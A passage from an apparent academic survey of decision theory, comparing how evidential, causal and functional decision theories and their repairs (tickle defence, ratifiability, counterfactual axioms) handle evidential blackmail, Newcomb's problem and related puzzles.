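- Averaging: if X and Y can't both be true and the agent prefers X to Y, then "X or Y" ranks strictly between them. If it is indifferent between X and Y, "X or Y" ranks level with both.
- Impartiality: suppose X and Y are incompatible and rank level. To find out whether the agent thinks them equally likely, take some Z that is incompatible with both and ranks higher or lower, and see whether "X or Z" ranks level with "Y or Z". The answer must be the same whichever Z one uses.
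- Continuity: if a series of ever weaker or ever stronger propositions closes in on X, and X ranks strictly between Y and Z, then from some point on the whole series ranks between Y and Z.

The mathematician Bolker proved that, for preferences of this kind, there are a probability function and a utility function such that each proposition ranks according to the agent's expected utility conditional on its being true. For an act, this expected utility is the quantity that EDT maximises.

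The agent that pays the researcher meets all four axioms, because its preferences come from that formula. Suppose the researcher is infallible, the message has arrived, and the agent is 60% confident that it will pay. In millions of dollars, the news that it pays is worth −100 and the news that it refuses is worth −150. "I pay or I refuse" is worth 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × (−150) = −120, which lies between the two, as averaging requires. Every proposition gets a single number, so the ordering is complete and transitive. Impartiality holds because, when two equally ranked propositions are each mixed with a third that ranks differently, the mixtures rank equally only if the two propositions are equally likely, whichever third proposition is used. Continuity holds because, as a sequence of propositions converges to X, their conditional expectations converge to that of X.

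An agent that refuses to pay can rank the news exactly as the payer does. After receiving the message, a follower of CDT would also be relieved to learn that it was about to pay, since this would mean there was no scandal, but it would still refuse. Gallow accepts the same consequence in Newcomb's problem, where he thinks an agent should sometimes be distressed to learn that it is choosing rationally. The axioms govern how welcome each piece of news is. The payer and the refuser may agree about that, but they disagree about whether to choose an act because it would be welcome news.

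### Savage's states and Joyce's suppositions

Savage's axioms govern how an agent ranks acts, where an act is a list that gives an outcome for each possible state of the world. His best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore any states in which they have the same outcome. Other axioms require the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and to judge which of two events is more likely regardless of the size of the prize for betting on the right one. An agent that satisfies all the axioms maximises expected utility, with one probability for each state.

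Because that probability is the same for every act, Savage's theory works only if the states are independent of the acts. If the states were "pass" and "fail", the theory would rank not studying above studying for the student. The axioms don't include a test of independence, so whoever sets up the problem has to choose suitable states, and the answer can depend on that choice.

With "scandal" and "no scandal" as the states, refusing is $100 million better in each, so a Savage agent refuses. But an evidentialist could object that states should be probabilistically independent of the act, and that these aren't, because once the message has come, a scandal is less likely if the agent pays. The evidentialist could instead use "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as the states. If the researcher is infallible, the agent is certain that the prediction is right whatever it does.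 Given that it is right, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so the agent pays without breaking any of Savage's axioms. A causal theorist will reply that "the prediction is right" is not a legitimate state, because the researcher has already made the prediction and the agent's act now helps to determine whether it is right. That reply relies on a causal principle that isn't among the axioms.

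Joyce's theorem, published in 1999, makes the missing part explicit. It starts from an agent's preferences and its judgements of likelihood under various suppositions. If these meet his axioms, the agent values an act A by a formula that Kment gives in this form:

U(A) = Σ_O P_A(O) · u(O)

Here O ranges over the outcomes, and P_A(O) is the probability of O supposing the agent does A. If P_A is the ordinary conditional probability, the formula gives EDT. If P_A reflects what A would bring about, it gives CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Joyce's conclusion that evidential and causal theorists agree about how to value prospects but disagree about "the correct epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate acts. They also use his theorem for FDT. The theorem therefore covers both agents that pay for good news and agents that refuse, so excluding those that pay requires restricting P_A or the choices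 directly.

### The causal axiom

The direct restriction is the amended dominance principle, which Gallow calls Causal Dominance. Each K describes everything not causally downstream of the choice. If B leads to a better result than A whichever K is true, the agent must prefer B to A.

In evidential blackmail, the relevant part of K is whether there is a scandal. The agent's results, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

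| | Scandal | No scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −250 | −100 |
| Refuse | −150 | 0 |

Refusing is better by 100 in both columns, so the axiom forbids paying. This holds however likely a scandal is and however the message changes that likelihood, because the comparison within each column uses no probabilities.

The result is the same in John's case. He can't affect how the coin landed, which round he is in, or what happened in any earlier round. Whatever these facts are, refusing to rig the device leaves him at least a dollar better off and exactly as likely to face torture. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that refusing dominates paying under FDT too.

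But the researcher can avoid the axiom with a small change to the message. Suppose the researcher promises to return the $100 million plus a dollar if the agent pays and there is a scandal. Paying is now a dollar better in the scandal column, so neither act is better in both columns and the axiom doesn't apply. An infallible researcher will never have to keep the promise, because agents who pay get the message only when there is no scandal. The EDT agent still pays, and the researcher keeps the $100 million.

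To close this gap, a causal theorist can restrict suppositions instead of choices. The requirement is that supposing an act must not change the probability of any fact the act doesn't affect:

P_A(K) = Pr(K), for every act A and every K

This gives both acts the same weights, so an act that is better in every column must have the higher average, and Causal Dominance follows. The requirement also applies when neither act is better in every column. The promised refund is now worth one dollar times the probability of a scandal, and the agent compares this with $100 million times the probability of no scandal. It refuses unless it is almost certain of a scandal.

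If the researcher is infallible, an agent that is sure it will refuse must conclude from the message that there is a scandal, and CDT then recommends paying to gain the extra dollar. If the agent thinks there is more than about a one in 100 million chance that it will pay, CDT recommends refusing. The loss at stake is negligible, but it is awkward that CDT's advice depends on what the agent expects itself to do.

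### Two boxes, and defection against a copy

The causal axiom also requires an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the past prediction belongs to K. A case in Soares and Fallenstein shows the drawback more clearly. Two identical, deterministic programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each knows that the other is identical. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Neither program's act causes the other's. Let p be the probability that the other cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the causal axiom requires defection whatever p is. Both programs defect and get 1, although each could have worked out that their acts would match and that they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

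Many causal theorists accept this. Allan Gibbard, William Harper, Lewis and Joyce have all defended defecting against one's copy. One of their reasons is that it is hard to keep the axiom in some cases and give it up in others. Kment gives a version of the argument from the friend who has seen inside the opaque box, in which the adviser is the agent itself with better information. The same argument supports refusing to pay the researcher, because an agent that knew whether there was a scandal would keep its money either way. Someone who accepts the argument in the scandal case needs a reason if they want to reject it in the box case.

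A causal theorist can also point out that somebody able to alter one of the two programs after the copying should make it defect, because the other will do whatever it was going to do anyway. Soares and Fallenstein, who are critics of CDT, agree. In the causal theorist's view, an agent choosing for itself is in the same position, since its choice doesn't change the other program. Soares and Fallenstein reply that altering one program breaks the match between them, whereas a program that reasons its way to defection doesn't break it, because its copy is going through the same reasoning. Somebody writing the program before the copying wouldn't want it to follow CDT.

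One-boxers therefore object to the columns themselves. The causal argument compares what the agent gets with what it would get if its act changed and its copy's did not, a case that can't happen. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048 displays 3159 while the sum is still 7336.

This objection also applies to the table for evidential blackmail. An infallible researcher never sends the message to a payer with a scandal or to a refuser without one, so the entries −250 and 0 are impossible once the message has arrived. Crossing them out leaves −100 for paying and −150 for refusing, which is why the EDT agent pays. Rejecting impossible combinations is therefore not enough for a one-boxer who wants to refuse. They need another way to fill in the table.

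### A bet on the past

The causal axiom faces a further problem, even in cases without predictors or copies. Kment discusses a bet devised by Arif Ahmed, in which an agent decides whether to raise its arm. The bet concerns the proposition P that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that the arm stays down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | +$10 | −$1 |
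| Keep it down | +$1 | −$10 |

The agent is certain that everything it does follows from the past and the laws of nature, and that it can't affect either. Raising its arm leaves it $9 better off whether P is true or false, so the causal axiom requires it to do so. But if the agent raises its arm, P is false and it loses $1, whereas if it keeps its arm down, P is true and it wins $1. The axiom therefore requires the agent to choose a certain loss over a certain gain.

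Kment agrees with Ahmed that the agent should keep its arm down, and he restricts the dominance principle to allow this. He proposes that an agent should evaluate an act only by possibilities in which the act is consistent with the facts it doesn't affect. The agent should therefore use EDT on the assumption that those facts already determine its act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. It should then average the two results, weighting each by how likely it thinks the corresponding assumption is.

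Kment's proposal seems right about the bet, but it would weaken the protection against the researcher. Fallenstein's agent is a program, and the researcher predicts its behavior by reading its source code. If the agent is certain that its code, its circumstances and the laws of nature already determine what it will do, Kment's rule requires it to use EDT, which recommends paying.

### News about the world and news about the act

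Gallow keeps most of the causal axiom but, unlike CDT, has the agent consider one kind of news that an act carries, namely how much good the act itself will do.

His example is a traveller choosing between Aleppo and Damascus, whose fairy godmother has left a cake in the city where she predicted the traveller would go. Only the cake matters, and it is worth 10. The chance of finding it is 90% if the traveller goes to Damascus and 60% if the traveller goes to Aleppo. Under CDT, a traveller who starts out more than 80% confident of going to Aleppo should go there, even though Damascus seems the obvious choice. This is because the cake's location is an unaffected fact, so the traveller has to use its present probability, which depends on where the traveller already expects to go.

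To choose between acts A and B, Gallow first calculates how much better A would be than B, on the evidence that one does A:

I_A(A, B) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) · [u(A, K) − u(B, K)]

He then calculates I_B(B, A) in the same way, on the evidence that one does B, and prefers the act with the higher figure. The probabilities are EDT's, so what the act indicates counts, but anything good or bad about K that the agent would get under both acts cancels out in the subtraction. The figure is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 for Damascus and 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 for Aleppo, so the traveller should go to Damascus, whatever they expected to do beforehand.

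Gallow doesn't discuss evidential blackmail, but under his formula the agent refuses to pay. Paying is $100 million worse than refusing whether or not there is a scandal, so the figure is −100 for paying and +100 for refusing. The harm from the scandal cancels out, and avoiding that harm was all that made paying look attractive. The agent also refuses when a refund is promised. Given that it pays, there is no scandal, and paying was $100 million worse than refusing. Given that it refuses, there is a scandal, and refusing was one dollar worse than paying. The smaller loss is better news, so the agent refuses without wavering as it would under CDT.

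On Gallow's view, it is still rational to take both boxes, which is always $1,000 better, and to defect against a copy, which is always 1 better. His position lies between EDT and CDT in cases like the cake, where the choice is evidence about facts that determine which act does more good.

With more than two options, his theory sometimes violates Causal Dominance. In a case from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent points to a white box or a black box and receives its contents. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expected the agent not to point to. She is always right about agents who point with their left hand, but no better than chance about those who use their right. Pointing with the right hand costs $1. Whichever box has the money, pointing to either box with the left hand is $1 better than pointing to the same box with the right, so Causal Dominance rules out using the right hand.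 Yet agents who use their left hand get nothing, while those who use their right average $49.

Gallow thinks it is rational to use the right hand here. His theory compares the options in pairs, and each comparison gives a reason whose strength is the difference between the two figures. The agent has a reason of strength 2 to prefer pointing to black with the left hand over pointing to black with the right, and a reason of strength 98 to prefer pointing to black with the right hand over pointing to white with the left. Together with the corresponding reasons for the other box, these form a cycle, so the agent can't act on all of them. Gallow's rule starts with the strongest reasons and discards any that would complete a cycle, which leaves the agent using the right hand. The researcher can't exploit this with the original demand, because that demand offers only two options, and between two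 options the rule never selects one that is worse in every column.

### Functional decision theory's version of the axiom

FDT keeps the form of the axiom but counts a fact as unaffected only if it doesn't depend on what the agent's decision procedure outputs. This dependence doesn't have to be causal.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to the same sum, although neither influences the other, because both answers depend on the same arithmetic. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink. Yudkowsky and Soares think an accurate prediction and the agent's act are related in the same way as the two calculators' answers, since both depend on what the agent's procedure outputs. If the prediction matched the act only by chance, the match would be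 like the calculators' shared colour.

Their formulas for the two theories are very similar. Write x for what the agent has observed, and E for expected value. "Do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting one variable by hand, updating whatever depends on it, and leaving everything else alone. The agent chooses the act a that maximises:

CDT: E(u | do(act = a), x)

FDT: E(u | do(output of the procedure on x = a))

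FDT differs from CDT both in which variable it sets and in how it treats the observation x. A follower of CDT takes x as given and asks which act is best. A follower of FDT asks what would follow if the procedure responded to x with a, including the possibility that the agent would never have observed x.

This lets a one-boxer fill in the blackmail table without impossible entries, using the losses of payers and refusers as they stood before the prediction. With an infallible researcher, payers and refusers both lose $150 million if there is a scandal, because a payer then gets no message and so doesn't pay. If there is no scandal, refusing is $100 million better.

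The axiom needs a small amendment to cover this, since refusing is no longer better in every column. Yudkowsky and Soares's own dominance principle has the right form. One act dominates another if switching to it is sometimes better and never worse, with everything that doesn't depend on the procedure's output held fixed. The amended axiom also rules out paying when a refund is promised. The infallible researcher never sends a payer the message when there is a scandal, so the refund would never be paid and doesn't change the payoffs in the table.

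In Newcomb's problem, the agent can hold fixed whether the predictor makes a mistake, but no longer the prediction itself. If the predictor is right, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If the predictor is wrong, taking one box yields nothing and taking both yields $1,001,000. Neither choice dominates, so FDT's axiom no longer requires two-boxing, and if the predictor has a 99% chance of being right, taking one box has the higher expected value. Against an exact copy, FDT's axiom requires cooperation, because the copy's act varies with the agent's and the only possible results are 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

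An FDT agent thus refuses the researcher without incurring the losses that a CDT agent does in Newcomb's problem and against the copy. Critics object that FDT sometimes requires an agent to knowingly accept a loss. A more basic difficulty is that one can't apply FDT's axiom without knowing what depends on the procedure's output.

### What depends logically on what

No accepted theory answers that question. Logic determines a deterministic procedure's output on a given input, just as it determines that 6288 + 1048 is 7336. When an FDT agent asks what would follow if its procedure gave some other output, it is usually supposing a contradiction, and the standard methods don't apply. Conditional probability is undefined when the supposition has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to draw logical connections as arrows in a diagram, as Pearl does with causal ones, but they weren't sure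 how to draw the arrows or how a change should spread along them.

Yudkowsky and Soares deal with the problem by assuming a diagram of the logical connections, which their formula takes as an input just as CDT's takes a causal diagram. They admit that Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, while nobody has done the same for logical structure. They call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

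In their defence, they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow range of such reasoning, mostly about how other people's predictions would change. They argue that CDT has a similar problem. A deterministic agent can take only one act, so a causal theorist who asks what would happen if it took another is also imagining something that couldn't have occurred.

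These replies make it plausible that the question has answers, but they don't supply them, and the answers matter outside the simplest cases. In evidential blackmail, it seems clear that the scandal doesn't depend on how the agent's procedure responds to e-mails. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who simulates the agent, it seems fairly clear that the prediction does depend on the procedure. It is less clear in Gallow's version of the problem, where television producers forecast contestants' choices from their social media accounts and do barely better than chance. If the forecasts depend even slightly on the contestant's decision procedure, FDT may recommend opening one door. If the producers only pick up on habits that tend to go with one choice, FDT recommends opening both, so two followers of FDT could agree about every physical fact of the case and still disagree about which doors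 to open.

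## Taking account of what the agent knows about its own choice

Defenders of EDT have mostly tried to repair it without adding anything about causes. They point out that an agent should condition on everything it knows, including what it knows about itself. They argue that once it does this, its acts are no longer evidence about facts those acts don't affect.

### The smoking lesion

The idea developed around the smoking lesion, a medical case that Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance of the cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

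Suppose 95% of smokers have the lesion and 5% of non-smokers do. The chance of cancer is then 94.1% given smoking and 5.9% given abstaining. Under EDT, smoking is worth $1,000 + 0.059 × $1,000,000 = $60,000 and abstaining is worth $941,000. The EDT agent therefore gives up a harmless pleasure because abstaining is evidence that it doesn't have the lesion.

The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that the lesion can influence the choice only through the agent's desires, and the agent can feel these before it chooses, as a "tickle" for a cigarette. An agent that has noticed the tickle has already had the bad news, and smoking adds nothing to it. The tickle therefore screens off the act from the cancer:

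Pr(cancer | tickle and smoke) = Pr(cancer | tickle and abstain)

As Vassend (2022) explains in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, the tickle lies on the causal path from the hidden cause to the act, so conditioning on the tickle has the same effect as conditioning on the hidden cause. If only people with the lesion feel the tickle, an agent that feels it has a 99% chance of cancer whether or not it smokes. Smoking is then worth $11,000 and abstaining $10,000, so the EDT agent smokes.

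Fallenstein distrusted the example because a program can often look up its own utility function, whereas people can be wrong about what they want. If the program updates on what it finds, it chooses correctly.

Critics of EDT now largely accept this defence of the smoking case. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the correlation couldn't hold in a population of EDT agents, since none of them would smoke, and they recommend that philosophers abandon the example. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, describe another way the correlation disappears. People who would otherwise smoke, but abstain to lower their probability of cancer, have the harmful gene as often as smokers do. The correlation came from people who abstained because they had no wish to smoke, and it doesn't extend to people who abstain for the sake of good news.

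### Applying the defence to the researcher's message

Eells wanted the defence to cover Newcomb's problem too. The predictor bases the forecast on the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent knows these, so its choice should tell it nothing more about the forecast. The relevant beliefs include beliefs about what the agent is going to do, so Eells described a process of deliberation, which *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) sets out. The agent calculates the value of each act, notices which one it is inclined towards, recalculates with that inclination as new evidence, and repeats this until nothing changes. Eells argued that by then the agent's acts would be probabilistically independent of everything it believed they didn't influence.

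If this is right, evidential blackmail fails. Suppose the agent receives the message and notices that it is inclined to pay. It concludes that the researcher expected this and that there is no scandal. If the inclination screens off the act, refusing gives no further evidence of a scandal, so the agent can save $100 million by refusing, and its inclination changes. It then notices that it is inclined to refuse and concludes that there is a scandal. Paying would add $100 million to the $150 million it has already lost, so it still refuses, and its deliberation ends.

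Abram Demski gave a shorter version of this argument in a comment under Fallenstein's post. It assumes that the case for paying is sound. The agent can follow that case, so it knows that it is the type that pays and that the researcher predicted this. When it supposes that it refuses, it still thinks the researcher expected payment, so the probability it gives the scandal doesn't change. Refusing is therefore better, which contradicts the assumption.

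Demski didn't believe the argument. He thought an agent that supposes it will refuse is likely to consider a world where the case for paying was never sound, the researcher wrote to it knowing it would refuse, and there is a scandal. He also described a program designed so that it can never be certain what it will do, which means it lacks the certainty the defence starts from.

His doubt can be made exact if the researcher is infallible. Let T be anything the agent knows about itself that leaves both acts possible. Then:

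Pr(predicted to pay | T and pay) = 1

Pr(predicted to pay | T and refuse) = 0

However detailed T is, the act is still decisive evidence about the prediction, and therefore about the scandal, so T doesn't screen anything off. If the agent's self-knowledge rules out refusing, the expectation conditional on refusing is undefined.

Soares and Fallenstein presented the case as one that Eells's defence doesn't cover, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge. The lesion affects the choice only through a desire, which the agent can detect before choosing. But an infallible researcher predicts the choice itself, and an agent who pays may have exactly the same desires as one who refuses.

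The defence is more plausible in Fallenstein's original story, where the researcher is extremely good but not infallible. It works if the researcher reads the agent's inclinations perfectly and is wrong only when the agent fails to act on them, because the inclinations then screen off the act. If the researcher instead makes random errors in forecasting the act, the inclinations don't screen it off and the defence fails.

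Philosophers still disagree about Eells's account of deliberation. Critics have used mathematical models of deliberation to argue against the tickle defence. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the defence does work in models based on an adequate understanding of rational deliberation, though he calls his proposal modest.

### Deciding and performing

Richard Jeffrey tried to get the same result by changing EDT's rule instead of relying on introspection. Agents do not always do what they have decided to do. Somebody who has decided to confess to a crime may have a stroke first, and a truth drug may extract a confession from somebody who had decided to stay silent. An agent can therefore suppose that it has decided on one act and ask what it would expect if it then performed another. Writing V for expected utility, an act A is ratifiable if:

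V(A | decide on A) ≥ V(B | decide on A), for every alternative B

Jeffrey proposed choosing only ratifiable acts, or, in his words as quoted by Sobel, choosing "for the person you expect to be when you have chosen". The rule doesn't mention causes, but it works only if decisions are separate from acts and come before them.

Jeffrey applied ratifiability to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike. Each gets four years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose each prisoner's decision is strong evidence of what the other does, but carrying out the decision adds no further evidence. A prisoner who has decided to confess expects four years, and would expect ten if something prevented the confession. A prisoner who has decided to stay silent expects one year, and would expect to go free if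 a truth drug forced a confession. Only confessing is ratifiable, which is the result Jeffrey wanted and is also the rational choice under CDT.

Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant that reverses this. Suppose whatever might prevent one prisoner from carrying out a decision would probably affect the other in the same way. A prisoner who has decided to confess now expects four years for confessing but only one for failing to confess, because the partner would fail too. Only silence is ratifiable. Jeffrey had endorsed his rule in 1981, but by the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* in 1983 he had given it up as a general solution because of this case.

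The same distinction determines whether ratifiability blocks evidential blackmail. Suppose the message has arrived and the researcher's forecast is always right, either about what the agent decides or about what it finally does. The agent's results, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| | Forecast matches the decision | Forecast matches the performance |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to pay, and pays | −100 | −100 |
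| Decides to pay, but refuses | 0 | −150 |
| Decides to refuse, and refuses | −150 | −150 |
| Decides to refuse, but pays | −250 | −100 |
| Ratifiable act | Refusing | Paying |

If the forecast matches the decision, an agent that has decided to pay knows there is no scandal, and it would be glad to find that the payment had failed. If the forecast matches the performance, a failed payment would mean that the researcher had foreseen the failure and that there is a scandal, so the agent has no reason to regret deciding to pay.

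Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the predictor is infallible about what the agent will do on receiving the letter, so the right-hand column applies. They can therefore say that ratification doesn't save an EDT agent, who "pays up even if she knows she is going to pay up".

Isaacs and Levinstein, by contrast, think a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict about John and the red lights. They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that no predictor anticipates his slips. Suppose John has decided to pay whenever he sees red. If he slips this time and doesn't pay, he learns nothing about what he did in the other round, so his probability of torture remains 86.7% and he has saved a dollar. If he has decided to refuse, the probability is 90% whether or not he slips. Only refusing is ratifiable. The verdict would change back if his slips in the two rounds were correlated,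 as in van Fraassen's variant.

Sobel thought van Fraassen's variant far-fetched, because it is hard to believe that two prisoners would have strokes at the same moment. His point also applies to a researcher who works from source code. The researcher can tell from the code what the program will decide, but not whether the power will fail before the transfer. Ratifiability therefore looks more protective against a realistic researcher than Yudkowsky and Soares's stipulation suggests, unless the failures come from bugs that the researcher can also see in the code.

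### Cases where nothing is ratifiable

A new difficulty arises if the researcher foresees only some slips. Suppose the forecast is always right when the agent does what it decided and right about half the time when it slips, and that slips are unrelated to scandals. An agent that has decided to pay expects to lose $100 million. If it slipped and refused, a scandal would be only 0.4% likely, and its expected loss would be $0.6 million. An agent that has decided to refuse is sure that it has lost $150 million, but if it slipped and paid, its expected loss would be only $100.6 million. Whichever act the agent decides on, the other has a lower expected loss, so neither is ratifiable.

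With Fallenstein's figures, refusing is ratifiable only if the researcher foresees less than about 0.8% of slips, and paying only if the researcher foresees more than about 99.8%. Between those figures, neither is ratifiable. The $1,000 termite letter, with an even chance of termites, has no such gap. Paying becomes ratifiable, and refusing stops being ratifiable, once the predictor foresees 0.1% of slips. The requirement therefore protects much less against small demands than against large ones.

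The standard objection to ratifiability is that it can forbid every option, and this is the reason Isaacs and Levinstein give for their scepticism. They cite Andy Egan's 2007 paper on counterexamples to CDT. *Egan and Agents* discusses the best-known case from that paper, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press. If he decides to press, he is probably a psychopath, and pressing would kill him. If he decides not to, he probably isn't one, and pressing would be safe. Neither option is therefore ratifiable, provided that the evidence about whether he is a psychopath comes from his decision and that a slip in carrying it out adds no more. Plain EDT tells Paul not to press, which most people think is right, so requiring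 ratifiability loses a good answer in this case.

One reply lets the agent stay undecided. In Death in Damascus, a man learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow, in whichever city Death has predicted he will be. He can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and he values survival at $1,000,000. Whichever city he supposes he has decided on, the other looks safer. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce suggest that a causal theorist should settle into a state of uncertainty in which neither option looks better, which here means a 50.05% chance of staying and a 49.95% chance of fleeing. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this man wastes $1,000 about half the time and dies anyway. The reply also makes it harder to carry out Eells's project of reconciling EDT with CDT. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends Huttegger's models to this case, where the reconciliation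 needs more questionable assumptions than in Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, also accepts that deliberation can end in indecision, and thinks that an agent with several stable states available should settle on the best. In his example, pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor expected the agent to press it, and pays $1 otherwise. On its own, this choice leaves the agent undecided. If the agent will afterwards bet that the prediction was right, winning 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't, both options become stable. Deciding to press then means losing 50 cents overall, while deciding not to press means gaining 50 cents, so the agent shouldn't press.

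Indecision is an awkward answer to blackmail, because an agent that is undecided between paying and refusing sometimes pays. Falling back on plain EDT whenever nothing is ratifiable would be worse. A researcher who forecasts decisions could exploit this rule by again promising a refund plus a dollar if there is a scandal. An agent that has decided to refuse would then rather pay, to gain the dollar, while an agent that has decided to pay would still rather refuse. Neither act is ratifiable, so the agent falls back on plain EDT and hands over $100 million.

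Sobel describes a case in which deliberation does settle, but on the wrong act. A cinema-goer wants popcorn and is nearly sure that it has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal signal if and only if there is popcorn, and that he will go for some if and only if the signal influences him. Going is therefore a sign that there is popcorn, and EDT recommends it. As he becomes surer that he will go, he becomes surer that there is popcorn. By the end of Eells's process, his act gives him no further evidence of popcorn, as Eells promised, but only because deliberating has convinced him that there is some. Going is also the only ratifiable act. Sobel concludes that making acts independent of the facts isn't enough if the agent does so by forming a bad belief.

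An evidentialist could answer as Price and Liu do about smoking. If the cinema-goer knows that he is inclined to go because of a calculation rather than a signal, his inclination is no evidence of popcorn. But this answer requires more self-knowledge than Eells's argument assumed, and it contradicts Sobel's stipulation that only the signal would make him go.

### Treating one's acts as independent of the past

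Some philosophers would avoid all these complications by requiring independence from the start. On their view, an agent that is deliberating must not treat its available acts as evidence about the past. For every act A and every fact K about the past:

Pr(K | A) = Pr(K)

This is the strongest form of the self-knowledge repair, and it blocks the exploits completely. Whether there is a scandal is already settled, so a scandal is equally likely if the agent pays or refuses, and the agent keeps its money. The same holds for John, whose captors have already tossed their coin. Conitzer's Beauty can no longer treat accepting a bet in a white room as a sign that she accepts in a black one, because the two choices are connected only through the character she brought to both. So she turns down bet 2, as she would under CDT.

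The drawback is that EDT now gives CDT's answers in other problems too. The agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against an exact copy of itself, because the prediction and the program it shares with the copy were both settled before it chooses. Evidentialists who valued EDT because one-boxers get rich would have little reason to keep it.

It is also doubtful that rational agents have such beliefs. An agent that knows the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way people choose would have to make an exception for its own present choice. Schwarz discusses the argument that Arif Ahmed considers the best one for making this exception. According to this argument, asking what one will do, during deliberation, amounts to asking what one should do. A gambling addict's past lapses are evidence that she will gamble tonight, but they are no reason to gamble. If the two questions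 are the same while she deliberates, she can't treat the lapses as evidence about what she will do.

Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention should be insensitive to such evidence. Schwarz isn't sure about this, but he also rejects the argument. He says that whether the gambler will gamble and whether to gamble are plainly different questions at the start of deliberation, and that they can differ even at the end if she doubts her own rationality. He also sees no harm in the evidence, because a predictor's having foreseen one-boxing makes one-boxing more likely without giving anybody a reason to do it. He and Ahmed both conclude that the requirement is unmotivated.

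*Egan and Agents* proposes a way to get the protection without the strange beliefs. The agent keeps its real probabilities but, where it can show that EDT would mislead it, decides with "fictive" ones that are equal across the acts. To test for this, it takes a fact it cares about that its act indicates but doesn't cause, and supposes that the fact is already settled. Whichever way it is settled, one of the acts being compared would be misleading evidence about it. The scandal is such a fact, so the agent would give it the same probability under both acts and refuse to pay. But the test depends on what the act causes, so the proposal borrows the notion of causation from CDT, which evidentialists had hoped to avoid.

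Price and Liu's evidentialist is more selective. She disregards a correlation only if one can show, without relying on disputed causal claims, that people who act on it do no better over a series of cases. People who give up smoking for the good news get cancer just as often, so she smokes. One-boxers get rich, so she takes one box. In evidential blackmail, payers do worse over a series of rumours but better over a series of messages received, so her answer depends on which series she counts, however well she knows herself.

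## Making counterfactuals agree with conditional expectations

Dewey's question allowed for axioms on an agent's counterfactuals as well as on its choices. One natural candidate, which we can call consistency under conditioning, is that an agent's beliefs about what would happen if it performed an act should fit what it expects to happen given that it performs the act. This axiom has a weak form that is hard to reject and a strong form that makes CDT and EDT agree.

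### The weak form and the strong form

A ⇒ S means "if the agent did A, S would result". Under the weak form, whenever the agent does A, A ⇒ S is true exactly when S is true. For example, if an agent pays and there is no scandal, it can't sensibly claim that there would have been a scandal if it had paid.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper gave CDT one of its classic formulations, derived the weak form from two principles. One is that S follows from A together with A ⇒ S. The other is that, for any A and S, either S would result from A or its opposite would. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, draws attention to a consequence that they also proved:

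Pr(A ⇒ S | A) = Pr(A ⇒ S and A) / Pr(A) = Pr(S and A) / Pr(A) = Pr(S | A)

The middle step replaces A ⇒ S with S, which the weak form allows because A is true on both sides. Once the agent conditions on doing A, its belief about what A would bring about becomes an ordinary conditional probability.

The strong form removes the words "given A" from the left-hand side. For every act A with a probability above zero, it requires:

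Pr(A ⇒ S) = Pr(S | A)

If this holds for every S the agent cares about, the counterfactual expectation of A equals its conditional expectation, and CDT recommends the same actions as EDT.

The lemma doesn't prove the strong form, which also requires Pr(A ⇒ S | A) = Pr(A ⇒ S). This equation means that doing A is no evidence about what A would bring about. What A would bring about depends on the unaffected facts, so in practice the act must be independent of those facts.

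The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about this. Suppose an agent facing the 99% predictor is 50% confident that it will take one box. On the causal reading, "if I took only the opaque box, I would get a million" is true just when the million is already there, so the statement's probability is 50%. Given that the agent takes one box, the statement's probability is 99%. This agent satisfies the weak form and violates the strong one, and a causal theorist sees nothing wrong with that.

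The strong form makes CDT and EDT agree but doesn't determine which of them should change. An agent could stop treating its acts as evidence about the past, and so refuse to pay the researcher, or it could keep its conditional probabilities and change its counterfactuals to match, and so pay. People who argue for the strong form usually mean the second option.

### Which moment the counterfactual starts from

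Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, hold that the disagreement about Newcomb's problem is partly about time. On their account, the probability of S on the causal supposition that one does A should be one's estimate of the objective chance of S given A.

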